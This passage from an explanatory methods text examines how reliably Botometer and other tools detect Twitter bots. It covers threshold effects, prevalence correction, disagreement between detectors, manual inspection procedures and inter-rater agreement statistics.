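Many benchmarks are about half bots, as in the first row, so their precision figures are too high for a platform where bots are a small minority. The last column shows the share of bots a researcher would report. It is far too low when 15% of accounts are bots, too high when 1% are, and accurate only when about 3% are.

### Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test of Botometer

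Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who define a bot as a fully automated account, chose accounts that a person could easily classify. The human accounts belonged to members of the German parliament and the US Congress. The bots were 928 "new bots", mostly from the botwiki archive, and 27 German-language bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also added the varol-icwsm dataset, which was part of Botometer's training data. From 3 March to 2 June 2019, a script requested a score for every account each midnight, collecting 374,724 valid scores for 4,134 accounts.

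The table uses each account's average score over the three months, from the version of the score that ignores language. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser calculated it after resampling the accounts so that 15% were bots, so guessing would score about 0.15 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

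| Accounts | Humans | Bots | AUC | Precision-recall area at 15% bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politicians and new bots | 502 | 928 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| varol-icwsm | 1,462 | 699 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| German politicians and new bots | 516 | 928 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| German politicians and German bots | 516 | 27 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| All accounts | 2,480 | 1,654 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first and third rows have the same bots, so the drop from 0.93 to 0.77 comes entirely from the politicians. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser take the drop as evidence that Botometer works better on English-language accounts. Language can't be the whole explanation, because Botometer's English score did better than its language-independent score on the German politicians and new bots (0.82 against 0.77).

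The threshold of 0.76 comes from Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger's study of German parties' followers. On the German politicians and new bots, it gave a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.10, so about three-quarters of the flagged accounts were human and nine-tenths of the bots were missed. The false-positive rate works out to about 5.6%, more than twice the rate for all accounts.

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, who work on Botometer, objected that the study may overstate false positives because it assumes that no politician's account uses automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser responded by inspecting the accounts of all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76. Only one showed any automation, which copied the politician's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others were largely inactive and had not tweeted during the study. This answers the objection well for those 27 accounts, but it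 doesn't show how many politicians with lower scores used scheduling tools.

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues also objected that the study leaves out suspended accounts, which could make both precision and recall look worse than they were. Of the five lists, only varol-icwsm lost many accounts, with 15% of its bots and 16% of its humans missing from the analysis. Its bots did not disappear more often than its humans, but the missing bots may have been the easiest to detect.

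The fourth version of Botometer, released in 2020, finds more bots than the earlier version, but it did not flag fewer humans on the merged test data described above. Both versions flagged more than a third of the humans there, far above the 2.45% calculated earlier, partly because the threshold was 0.5 rather than 0.76 and partly because the merged data contain some doubtful labels and accounts that are harder to classify. At these error rates, if 15% of accounts were bots, only about 28% of those either version flagged would be bots.

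Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues then added Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's accounts to the fourth version's training data, so repeating the test on those accounts would show little about how it performs on new ones. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that the fourth version performs better overall, but they object that it is unclear what type of bot it identifies, that it has too little training data in other languages, and that its scores may change over time.

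### Scores that cross the threshold

Botometer scores an account using its latest 200 tweets and tweets that mention it, so the score changes as people post. *Botometer 101*, by Yang and colleagues, plots the score of an account that posted about 16 tweets a week, and the score kept fluctuating from September 2020 to November 2021.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser counted the accounts that crossed a threshold at least once in their three months of data. They did this for Botometer's bot score and for its complete automation probability.

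| Accounts | Crossed a bot score of 0.76 | Crossed a complete automation probability of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| New bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| varol-icwsm bots | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| varol-icwsm humans | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

An account had about 90 chances to cross the threshold, and one stray score was enough, so the table doesn't mean that a quarter of the new bots change category from one day to the next. The total number of flagged accounts can also stay steady if as many accounts rise above the threshold as fall below it. But the list of flagged accounts changes, which matters for a study of what those accounts did.

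Averaging several weeks of scores would reduce the problem, but researchers who now rely on Botometer's archive can use only the scores it holds, even those close to the threshold.

### Complete automation probability

Many users read the bot score as a probability, which it is not. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, describe how they tried to give these users a real probability. They took the scores of the labelled bots and the labelled humans, fitted a smooth curve to each set, and combined the curves using Bayes' rule:

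*p*(bot | *S*) = 0.15 × *p*(*S* | bot) / [0.15 × *p*(*S* | bot) + 0.85 × *p*(*S* | human)].

Here *S* is the account's score, and 0.15 is the assumed share of bots on Twitter. The result is the complete automation probability, or CAP, which Botometer has supplied since May 2018.

Suppose a score is nine times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts are bots, an account with that score has a 90% chance of being a bot. If 15% are bots, the chance is 61%, and if 1% are, it is 8%. Botometer would give a CAP of 61% in all three cases because it assumes a 15% starting figure for every account. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of suspicious accounts would need a higher starting figure.

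The 15% is the top of a range that Varol and colleagues published in 2017. Models trained only on their hand-labelled accounts gave a bot share of up to 15%, and models trained only on the older honeypot accounts gave 9%. Varol and colleagues concluded that such estimates depend heavily on how bots are defined and how sophisticated they are. Gallwitz and Kreil add that the 15% came from an earlier version of Botometer and that nobody checked its results by hand.

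The Botometer team has also described the CAP in two ways. In 2019 the team called it the chance that an account with exactly a given score is a bot, but *Botometer 101* calls it the chance that an account with that score or higher is a bot. The second figure is normally larger because it also covers accounts with more bot-like scores.

*Botometer 101* gives the example of a score of 0.96 with a CAP of 90%, which means that 10% of the accounts scoring above 0.96 are human. Yang and colleagues call this a false-positive rate of 10%, but that term normally refers to the share of humans that are flagged, and their figure is the share of flagged accounts that are human. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data, 41% of flagged accounts were human and 2.45% of humans were flagged, so confusing the two rates would produce an error of a factor of about 17.

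Using the CAP instead of the bot score makes little difference to how well Botometer ranks accounts, since the CAP is calculated from the bot score. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured an AUC of 0.86 for the CAP and 0.85 for the bot score on all their accounts. A CAP threshold of 0.25, which another research team had used, gave a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.29.

### Does a threshold assume the answer?

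Gallwitz and Kreil argue that counting bots with a threshold is circular. In the studies they criticise, researchers run accounts that discuss a topic through Botometer. The researchers then choose a threshold by looking at the scores, or accept the usual 0.5, and report the share of accounts above it as the share of bots.

Like their criticism of human labellers, this argument rests on Bayes' rule, under which the best decision about an account depends partly on how common bots are. A researcher therefore needs to know the prevalence of bots to choose the best threshold, and choosing a threshold means assuming a prevalence. Botometer's calibrated score, for example, assumes that bots and humans are about equally common, so an account that scores 0.5 is equally likely to be either. If only 15% of accounts are bots, an account must score 0.85 for the same odds. A researcher who expects many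 bots will choose a lower threshold and so count more accounts as bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil scored the followers of seven German parties in May 2019. With a threshold of 0.76, they classified 51.8% of the followers as bots, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the share to 67%. When they inspected a sample of the accounts that scored above 0.76, they judged that none was a bot.

The argument holds for any study that reports the flagged share as the prevalence without measuring the classifier's errors. Gallwitz and Kreil go further and conclude that there is little hope that tools like Botometer can be of any use for estimating prevalence. That doesn't follow, because counting bots doesn't require deciding correctly about each account. If *q* is the share of accounts flagged, then

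*q* = *Rb* + *f*(1 − *b*), and so *b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*R* − *f*).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's rates, if 5.1% of accounts are flagged, the estimate is (5.1 − 2.45) / (20 − 2.45), or 15%. Suppose a lower threshold had a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It would flag 17.5% of the same accounts, and the estimate would still be (17.5 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 15%, so it no longer depends on the threshold. Researchers can measure *R* on known bots and *f* on known humans without knowing how common bots are.

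The correction works only if the error rates are right for the accounts in the study. In the example with 5.1% flagged, a true false-positive rate of 3.45% would mean that 10% of the accounts were bots, and a rate of 1.45% would mean almost 20%. The rates for the German politicians give a negative number of bots, so the researcher can tell that they don't fit. Other wrong rates can give a plausible number, and the researcher may not notice the error.

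*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) reviews published estimates and finds that most put spam accounts at between 9% and 21% of Twitter accounts, with an average of about 12.5%. It treats the estimates as reliable partly because the studies make errors in both directions. It also quotes error rates from Varol and colleagues, whose classifier flagged 15% of humans and missed 11% of bots at its best threshold. Errors at those rates wouldn't cancel if 12.5% of accounts were bots, because the classifier would flag 24% of all accounts. It would flag 15% even if there were no bots. Varol and colleagues' own estimates came from several models, so they can't be corrected with this one pair of rates.

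Recall is the harder rate to measure because known humans are much easier to find than known bots. Researchers can measure it only on bots they know about, and the bots nobody has found are probably the ones classifiers tend to miss. If the measured recall is too high, the corrected prevalence will be too low.

### Testing Botometer on known people

Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on lists of people whose identity was not in doubt and counted those who scored above 0.5.

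| List | Date | Flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | April 2018 | 47% |
| US Congress | May 2019 | 0.4% |
| NASA-related accounts | May 2019 | 10.5% |
| Nobel laureates | May 2019 | 12% |
| Female directors | May 2019 | 14% |
| Reuters journalists | May 2019 | 17.7% |
| UN Women staff | May 2019 | 21.9% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | May 2019 | 35.9% |

*The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, a 2019 opinion piece by Gallwitz and Kreil, gives slightly different numbers, with 33% for the dpa staff and 7 of 68 Nobel laureates, or about 10%. With only 68 people, the true flagging rate for accounts like theirs could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The piece also reports that Botometer flagged 60 of 515 members of the German parliament.

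Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the result for Congress improved because the Botometer team had added members of Congress to the training data as examples of humans. The dates fit, since the third version replaced the second on 11 May 2018, between the two tests. Its new training data included nearly 6,000 celebrities. However, the third version also calculated scores differently, so 0.5 did not mean the same thing in both tests. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results, with far better scores for US politicians than for German ones, would also make sense if Botometer had learned from American public figures.

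Cresci and colleagues reply that public figures are not typical users, and that anyone can make a detector look bad by choosing the right test accounts. The first objection applies less to journalists and an agency's staff than to heads of government. On the second, Gallwitz and Kreil accept that hand-picked lists can't show how reliable Botometer is in a real study.

The lists do show that Botometer's false-positive rate varied between groups of people. In the same month and at the same threshold, it flagged 0.4% of one group and 35.9% of another. A researcher correcting a count of bots therefore can't take *f* from another paper and has to measure it on humans like those in the study.

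Gallwitz and Kreil also tested Botometer on known bots in May 2019. It missed 36% of those on a New Scientist list and 60.7% of those from botwiki. With the botwiki miss rate and a false-positive rate of 12%, Botometer would flag 16% of all accounts if 15% were bots, but 63% of the flagged accounts would be human. A count that agrees with earlier estimates is therefore not evidence that the flagged accounts are bots.

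### Choosing a threshold

According to Yang and colleagues in *Botometer 101*, published studies most often use a threshold of 0.5, and some use 0.7 or 0.8. They show that the choice can reverse a result. They collected 2,000 tweets for each of three cashtags, two for cryptocurrencies ($SHIB and $FLOKI) and one for Apple ($AAPL). With a threshold of 0.5, both cryptocurrencies had a larger share of tweets from likely bots than Apple. With 0.7, Apple had the largest share. The order changed because many of the cryptocurrency scores were close to 0.6, while more of the Apple scores were close to 1.

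A better way is to label some accounts from the study by hand and see which threshold fits them. Pew Research Center did this for a 2018 study of who posts links on Twitter. A third party labeled 206 accounts, and a threshold of about 0.43 classified the most accounts correctly. In a second sample of 100 accounts, the best threshold was also below 0.5. An accuracy of around 85% measured on 206 accounts has a margin of error of about 5 points, so several nearby thresholds might do equally well.

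*The Botization of Science?* (2023), a study of bots that share scientific papers, compares many rules on a checked sample. The published percentages fit a sample of 1,180 accounts, 172 of them bots, only if the precision and recall columns were swapped. As printed, recall rises when the threshold goes from 0.5 to 0.6, which is impossible because a higher threshold can't catch more bots. The table below swaps the columns back.

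| Rule | Accounts flagged | Bots among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.5 | 218 | 146 | 67% | 85% | 91.7% |
| Score above 0.6 | 169 | 133 | 79% | 77% | 93.6% |
| Score above 0.5 and more than 4 tweets | 141 | 136 | 96% | 79% | 96.5% |

The third rule is the most accurate and would be the best for listing bots to study, but not for counting them, because it finds 141 bots where there are 172. The second rule flags 169, almost the right number, because the 39 bots it misses nearly cancel the 36 humans it wrongly flags. These errors would no longer cancel in a population with a different share of bots.

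The activity requirement helps because accounts with few tweets give a classifier little data. Gallwitz and Kreil found that a new account with a single tweet gets a score close to the maximum. Requiring a few tweets removes many such false positives, but it also leaves quiet accounts out of the count.

The right balance also depends on who is using the tool. Yang, Varol and colleagues surveyed 731 visitors to Botometer's website in 2018. Occasional users worried more about humans being called bots, while people who used the tool at least weekly worried more about missed bots. An advertiser checking a celebrity's followers and a person checking their own account could reasonably want different thresholds.

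### When detectors disagree

Another team may use a different detector. In *Bot, or not?* (2021), Franziska Martini and three colleagues ran three detection methods on five political discussions and found that the methods disagreed. Cresci and colleagues cite the study as one of several warnings that the result depends on the detector.

*Insights into elections* applied Botometer, DeBot and a third detector, Bot-hunter, to tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections. Together they identified 254,492 accounts as bots, but all three agreed on only eight. The choice of detector also affected what the bots seemed to do. Bots found by Bot-hunter and DeBot engaged humans at rates of 6.09% and 5.03%, compared with 2.27% for those found by Botometer.

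Some of this disagreement is expected. DeBot detects accounts that tweet at matching times, while Botometer evaluates each account individually. The number of accounts that all three tools flag also can't exceed the length of the shortest list. Still, researchers who each used a different one of the three would have studied almost entirely different sets of bots.

Different detectors can also lead to different conclusions about whether a discussion has a bot problem. In early 2020, an analysis of tweets about the Australian bushfires using the free tool tweetbotornot suggested widespread bot-like behaviour. *#ArsonEmergency and Australia's "Black Summer"* (2020) used Botometer's CAP on 2,512 accounts in the same discussion and found that most were human. It offers several explanations: the CAP covers only full automation, tweetbotornot may also react to troll-like behaviour, and the two analyses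 may have collected different tweets.

Other studies report similar totals from different tools. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) reports that Botometer classified 25.29% of accounts as bots and that Bot Sentinel, which looks for a broader class of inappropriate accounts, flagged 26.53%. The paper treats this as validation, but similar totals don't show that the two tools flagged the same accounts. Two tools with these totals would agree on about 62% of accounts even if their choices were unrelated.

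Cresci and colleagues suggest applying several models to confirm a prediction. Suppose two detectors each have the error rates that Varol and colleagues measured, and 15% of accounts are bots. Each detector alone has a precision of 51%. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to flag an account raises precision to 86% and lowers recall from 89% to 79%. Detectors trained on the same datasets will share many mistakes, so the real gain in precision would be smaller. If the detectors look for different kinds of bot, requiring agreement can miss bots, because an account that only one of them flags may still be a bot. In the midterm data, requiring all three detectors to agree would have left eight accounts.

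## Checking flagged accounts by hand

To correct a count of bots, researchers need the classifier's error rates on the accounts in their study. The most direct way to measure those rates is to have people inspect some of the accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil did this for two published studies and found that nearly all the accounts they inspected that had been flagged as bots belonged to people.

### Two lists of supposed bots

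Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger reported that the share of social bots among the followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. At 9.9%, about 83,000 of the 838,026 followers would be bots. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the study in May 2019 with the same threshold of 0.76 because, they say, Keller and Klinger could not give them a single credible example. Botometer flagged 270,572 of the 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once, which is the 51.8% mentioned earlier.

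Gallwitz and Kreil doubted that the share of bots had grown fivefold in 20 months while the parties were losing followers. Botometer's version change in May 2018 may explain part of the jump, since a score of 0.76 probably didn't mean the same thing before and after it.

Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score and examined every 2,500th, 109 in all. They looked for unusual timing, checked which software had sent the tweets, and read each account's posts and its exchanges with other users. They found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, including that of a woman who had asked Microsoft for help in 2017. Long inactivity seemed to explain many of the other high scores. A local party branch probably scored high because it posted to Twitter from Facebook and Instagram, and six people had sent tweets through mobile games.

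The other list came from Adam Dunn and colleagues, who had studied how much vaccine-critical content Twitter users saw from bots. It was the only list of flagged accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil could get from a peer-reviewed study using Botometer. Every account on it had tweeted about vaccines, so it contained few dormant accounts. At a threshold of 0.5, Botometer had flagged 197,971 of 5,124,906 accounts, just under 4%.

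Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th flagged account, 132 in all, of which 11 no longer existed. They found no automation in 116 of the other 121. Many of these belonged to doctors, nurses and health researchers who used their real names, and at least two had merely retweeted an appeal for a canine blood donor that mentioned vaccinations. The remaining five accounts used some automation, but none spread vaccine-critical material. They included a feed of Dutch research jobs and a hospital doctor's account that posted through a commercial service.

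Gallwitz and Kreil also describe two checks by other teams. In a study of the debate about masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, He et al. inspected 500 random users and found no bots, though Botometer had flagged 29 of them. Poddar et al. inspected all 68 accounts that Botometer had flagged in a sample of 675 and found one automated account, which shared articles from a personal blog.

### Inspections that found more bots

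Other inspectors found many more bots among flagged accounts. Bruns (2019), in *Bots in the German Twittersphere*, describes a project that mapped the most central German-language accounts on Twitter. The team inspected by hand the 50 most central accounts that scored 0.75 or higher on Botometer and judged about 65% of them to be bots. Some posted pictures, famous quotes or news, some automatically followed back anyone who followed them, and some promoted pirated software.

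For Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018), the study of link-sharers mentioned earlier, researchers labelled 100 random accounts by hand. Against those labels, the best threshold, 0.37, had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.86. Those figures are possible only if the researchers judged at least 21 accounts to be automated.

| Accounts | How the inspectors chose them | Inspected | Judged to be bots |
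|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | Every 2,500th flagged account | 109 | 0 |
| Vaccine tweeters (Dunn and colleagues' list) | Every 1,500th flagged account | 121 | 5 |
| Mask debate (He and colleagues) | Random users | 500 | 0 |
| Vaccine debate (Poddar and colleagues) | All flagged accounts | 68 | 1 |
| Central German-language accounts | The 50 most central flagged accounts | 50 | about 65% |
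| Accounts sharing links (Pew) | Random accounts | 100 | at least 21 |

The kind of account explains some of the difference. Automation is useful for posting links all day, and an account with many followers is unlikely to have tweeted only once. In spot checks for *Bots among Us*, an early summary of the German project, Münch, Puschmann and colleagues (2019) found that inactivity led to high scores. They expected their estimate of 11% bots to fall once they allowed for this. The definition of a bot matters too, since Gallwitz and Kreil's is narrow and doesn't cover a bot that posts famous quotes. The inspectors may also have differed in how readily they called an account a bot. These effects can't be separated, because no two teams inspected the same accounts.

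### How much zero in 109 rules out

A sample with no bots can come from a population that has some. If a share *r* of the flagged accounts were bots, the chance of finding none among 109 random ones would be (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁹. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 2.7%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the sample size, gives 2.8%. So the inspection is compatible with up to about 7,500 bots among the 270,572 flagged followers.

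Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best guess for the number of bots among all the followers is zero. They did not inspect any unflagged accounts, so they assume that Botometer does no worse than chance, meaning that bots are no more common among the unflagged followers than among the flagged ones. On that assumption, at most about 14,400 of the 521,991 followers were bots, compared with about 51,700 under Keller and Klinger's published figure of 9.9%. The inspection is therefore strong evidence against that figure, but much weaker evidence that the true number is zero.

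A broader definition of a bot would also change the result. Gallwitz and Kreil mention eight accounts in the sample that had posted through a game or from another platform. Most people wouldn't call someone a bot for sharing a game score, but if a strict inspector counted all eight as bots because they were partly automated, 93% of the flagged accounts would still be false positives.

### The reply to Gallwitz and Kreil

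Cresci and colleagues object that Gallwitz and Kreil published no labelling guide and changed their criteria within the study, as described in the section on labelling. The published numbers show how much this could matter:

- **Missing accounts.** Gallwitz and Kreil left out the 11 deleted accounts and then estimated that about 190,000 of the 197,971 accounts on Dunn's list were human, which assumes that the deleted accounts resembled the rest. If all 11 were bots, the sample would have 16 bots in 132 (12%), and about 174,000 of the accounts would be human.
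- **Accounts that repost through software.** Counting them as bots adds at most the eight accounts in the party sample.
- **Automated news feeds.** This objection seems to concern accounts such as @Reuters, which Gallwitz and Kreil give as an example of a human account that Botometer got wrong. It has little bearing on either sample.

None of these changes would bring the share of bots among the flagged accounts close to half. The missing guide is a more serious problem for the claim that not one account was a social bot, because the narrow definition depends on who runs an account and why, which an inspector can't see from a profile. Kreil had also been arguing publicly since 2017 that social bot research was mistaken. He and Gallwitz knew that Botometer had flagged every account they inspected, and they report no measure of how often they agreed. They did publish the account names with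 a comment on each, so that others could check their judgements.

In *Botometer 101*, Yang and colleagues share the earlier objection that critics can choose test accounts on which the tool does badly. The party followers were hard for Botometer to classify because so many were dormant. But Gallwitz and Kreil did not pick individual accounts, and they got much the same result on the vaccine list, which had few dormant accounts.

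Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed". Cresci and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that tests of one tool can't show this. They cite some studies in which platforms removed accounts after the researchers identified them, and others whose findings matched removals that platforms made independently.

Both sides agree that researchers should check a tool's output by hand. Cresci and colleagues recommend doing so even with a well-established detector. Yang and colleagues advise labelling a batch of accounts from the study to find out whether Botometer is useful for it.

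### An inspection procedure

Much of the following procedure comes from the recommendations of Rauchfleisch and Kaiser and of Cresci and colleagues.

1. Write down the definition of a bot and the labelling guide before looking at any accounts. The definition should match the one behind the classifier's training data. If it doesn't, the researchers should explain how the difference affects the results.
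2. Save each account's profile and posts when the classifier scores it. Raters then judge the same material as the classifier, and accounts that disappear later stay in the sample.
3. Draw one random sample from the flagged accounts and another from the unflagged ones. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise inspecting every flagged account if there are few enough.
4. Sample each language and topic separately if the classifier may work better on some than on others, and use raters who read the language.
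5. Mix the samples and hide the scores. Raters who know that a classifier flagged an account may look for reasons to agree with it, or to disagree.
6. Have at least two raters judge each account independently, with "can't tell" as an allowed answer.
7. Measure how well the raters agree before they discuss any account. Then ask another rater to settle the accounts on which they differ.
8. Repeat the scoring and the inspection later, because scores change over time. Publish the account numbers, the labels and the guide.

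Gallwitz and Kreil published their accounts and sampled evenly across the scores, but they inspected no unflagged accounts and knew that every account in the sample had a high score. He et al. sampled 500 users at random, so their sample included both flagged and unflagged accounts and their result applies to the whole debate they studied. By their criteria, at most about 0.6% of the users were bots.

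### Krippendorff's alpha

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Like the kappa statistics in the section on labelling, it corrects for agreement by chance. It also works with any number of raters and when some raters have skipped some accounts. The formula is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

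With two raters who both answer "bot" or "human" for every account, *D*ₒ is the share of accounts on which they differ. To get *D*ₑ, put all the answers in one pile and work out the chance that two answers drawn from it differ. If the pile holds *n* answers, of which *n*_b are "bot" and *n*_h are "human", then

*D*ₑ = 2 × *n*_b × *n*_h / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Suppose two raters judge 20 accounts. They both answer "bot" for 6 and "human" for 12, and they differ on 2. The observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, is 2/20, or 0.10. Together they gave 40 answers, 14 of them "bot" and 26 "human", so the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ, is 2 × 14 × 26 / (40 × 39), or 0.467. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.467, or 0.79.

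The table compares this with a sample in which bots are rarer.

| Both answer "bot" | Both answer "human" | Raters differ | Raw agreement | *D*ₑ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 90% | 0.467 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 17 | 2 | 90% | 0.185 | 0.46 |

Raw agreement is 90% in both samples. In the second, however, the raters agree on only one bot and differ on two other accounts, which is little evidence that they can recognise bots. Social scientists usually want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. With 20 accounts, one different answer can change alpha a lot, so researchers should calculate it on the whole inspected sample. Free software can do this, including the online tool that *K-Alpha Calculator* describes.

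### Estimating the number of bots

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 accounts. Raters inspect 200 flagged accounts and find 60 bots, then inspect 200 unflagged accounts and find 4.

| | Accounts | Inspected | Bots found | Estimated bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 300 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 64 | 480 |

An estimated 4.8% of the accounts are bots, less than half of the 10% that the classifier flagged. Dividing the 64 bots by the 400 inspected accounts would overestimate the share at 16%, because the raters inspected one in five flagged accounts but only one in 45 unflagged ones.

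The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 200),

or about 1.9 percentage points. The unflagged sample supplies 88% of the variance under the square root, even though it contains only four bots, because each of its accounts stands for 45 others. Mistaking two more humans for bots in that sample would raise the estimate from 4.8% to 5.7%, while the same mistakes in the flagged sample would raise it only to 4.9%. A further check is therefore most useful for the unflagged accounts that the raters called bots.

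Extra inspections should also go mostly to unflagged accounts. Inspecting 800 of them instead of 200 would cut the margin to about 1.1 points, if the share of bots stayed at 2%. The classifier adds little precision here, since inspecting 400 accounts drawn at random from all 10,000 would give a margin of about 2.1 points. Sampling flagged and unflagged accounts separately is more useful for finding bots to study, since 400 random accounts would contain only about 19 bots.

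On these accounts, the same inspection gives the classifier a precision of 30%, a recall of 300/480, or about 63%, and a false-positive rate of 700/9,520, or about 7%. The recall is very uncertain because finding 4 bots in 200 unflagged accounts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%. That range would mean 50 to 450 bots among all the unflagged accounts, and a recall between 40% and 86%.

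Rauchfleisch and Kaiser suggest also calculating alpha between the classifier's labels and the human ones. In the example, the two agree on 91% of the 10,000 accounts, but alpha is only 0.36, because most of that agreement is on accounts that are obviously human. The calculation should use the estimates for all 10,000 accounts. On the 400 inspected accounts alone, alpha would be 0.19, because half of those are flagged accounts, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

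Sampling each language separately can change the estimate again. Suppose the 1,000 flagged accounts are 500 English and 500 German, and the raters find 50 bots in 100 English accounts and 10 in 100 German ones. The total is still 60 in 200, or 30%, which would imply 150 bots among the German accounts. The German sample alone gives a better estimate of 50.

Inspecting only the flagged accounts gives a lower limit on the number of bots. On Dunn's list, 5 of the 121 accounts inspected were automated, and at that rate there would be about 8,200 among all the flagged accounts. If 1% of the 4.9 million unflagged accounts were automated, there would be another 49,000. Nobody inspected the unflagged accounts, so the list can't show how many bots took part in the vaccine debate.

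### What inspectors miss

The raters' mistakes carry over into an estimate from inspection. If the raters in the example recognised only half of the bots in each sample and never mistook a human for one, the true share of bots would be 9.6%, not 4.8%. The margin of error doesn't account for such mistakes. Alpha may not reveal them either if the raters share them, because it does not distinguish systematic bias from random error, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out. Adding known bots to the sample, like the difficult test questions recommended for labelling, would show how often the raters miss bots of that kind.

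Inspection also fails on accounts that have disappeared. Gallwitz and Kreil had only account numbers for the 11 deleted accounts on Dunn's list, and they could not trace them through the Internet Archive. Researchers who lack saved posts can at least report two estimates, one counting all the missing accounts as bots and the other counting them as human.

Bots that look human when viewed individually are the hardest to catch. The crowdworkers described earlier missed most of them, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser believe that experienced researchers can still identify them by combining classifiers with detailed manual investigation. Comparing accounts is difficult in a small sample, though. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled one flagged account in 2,500, so a botnet of 1,000 flagged accounts would have contributed 0.4 accounts to their sample on average. They would rarely have seen two of its members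 and been able to notice that the accounts behaved alike.

Raters can get around this by comparing each sampled account with the whole dataset. They can look for other accounts that posted the same text within seconds, were created on the same day, or linked to the same obscure site. They can also examine the follower network. Münch and colleagues found groups of high-scoring accounts isolated from the rest of the German-language network and identified them as botnets.

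Timing can link accounts whose posts look ordinary. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, studied accounts run by South Korea's intelligence service in 2012 and grouped them by whether they tweeted on the same days. If two unrelated accounts were each active on 30 of 200 days, they would share about 4.5 active days (30 × 30 / 200). They would be very unlikely to share 28 by chance, but a common interest could explain it if, for example, both people tweet only when their team plays. The accounts should therefore be compared with others that follow the same subject.

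Coordination is evidence that accounts share an operator or a plan, but they may not be automated, as the follow trains described earlier show. The labelling guide should therefore have separate entries for coordination and automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser consider methods based on group behaviour promising, but warn that researchers can choose the thresholds for these as arbitrarily as those for bot scores. If raters find a group through one sampled account, they should report its other members separately and leave them out of the sample's totals, because those accounts were not sampled at random.
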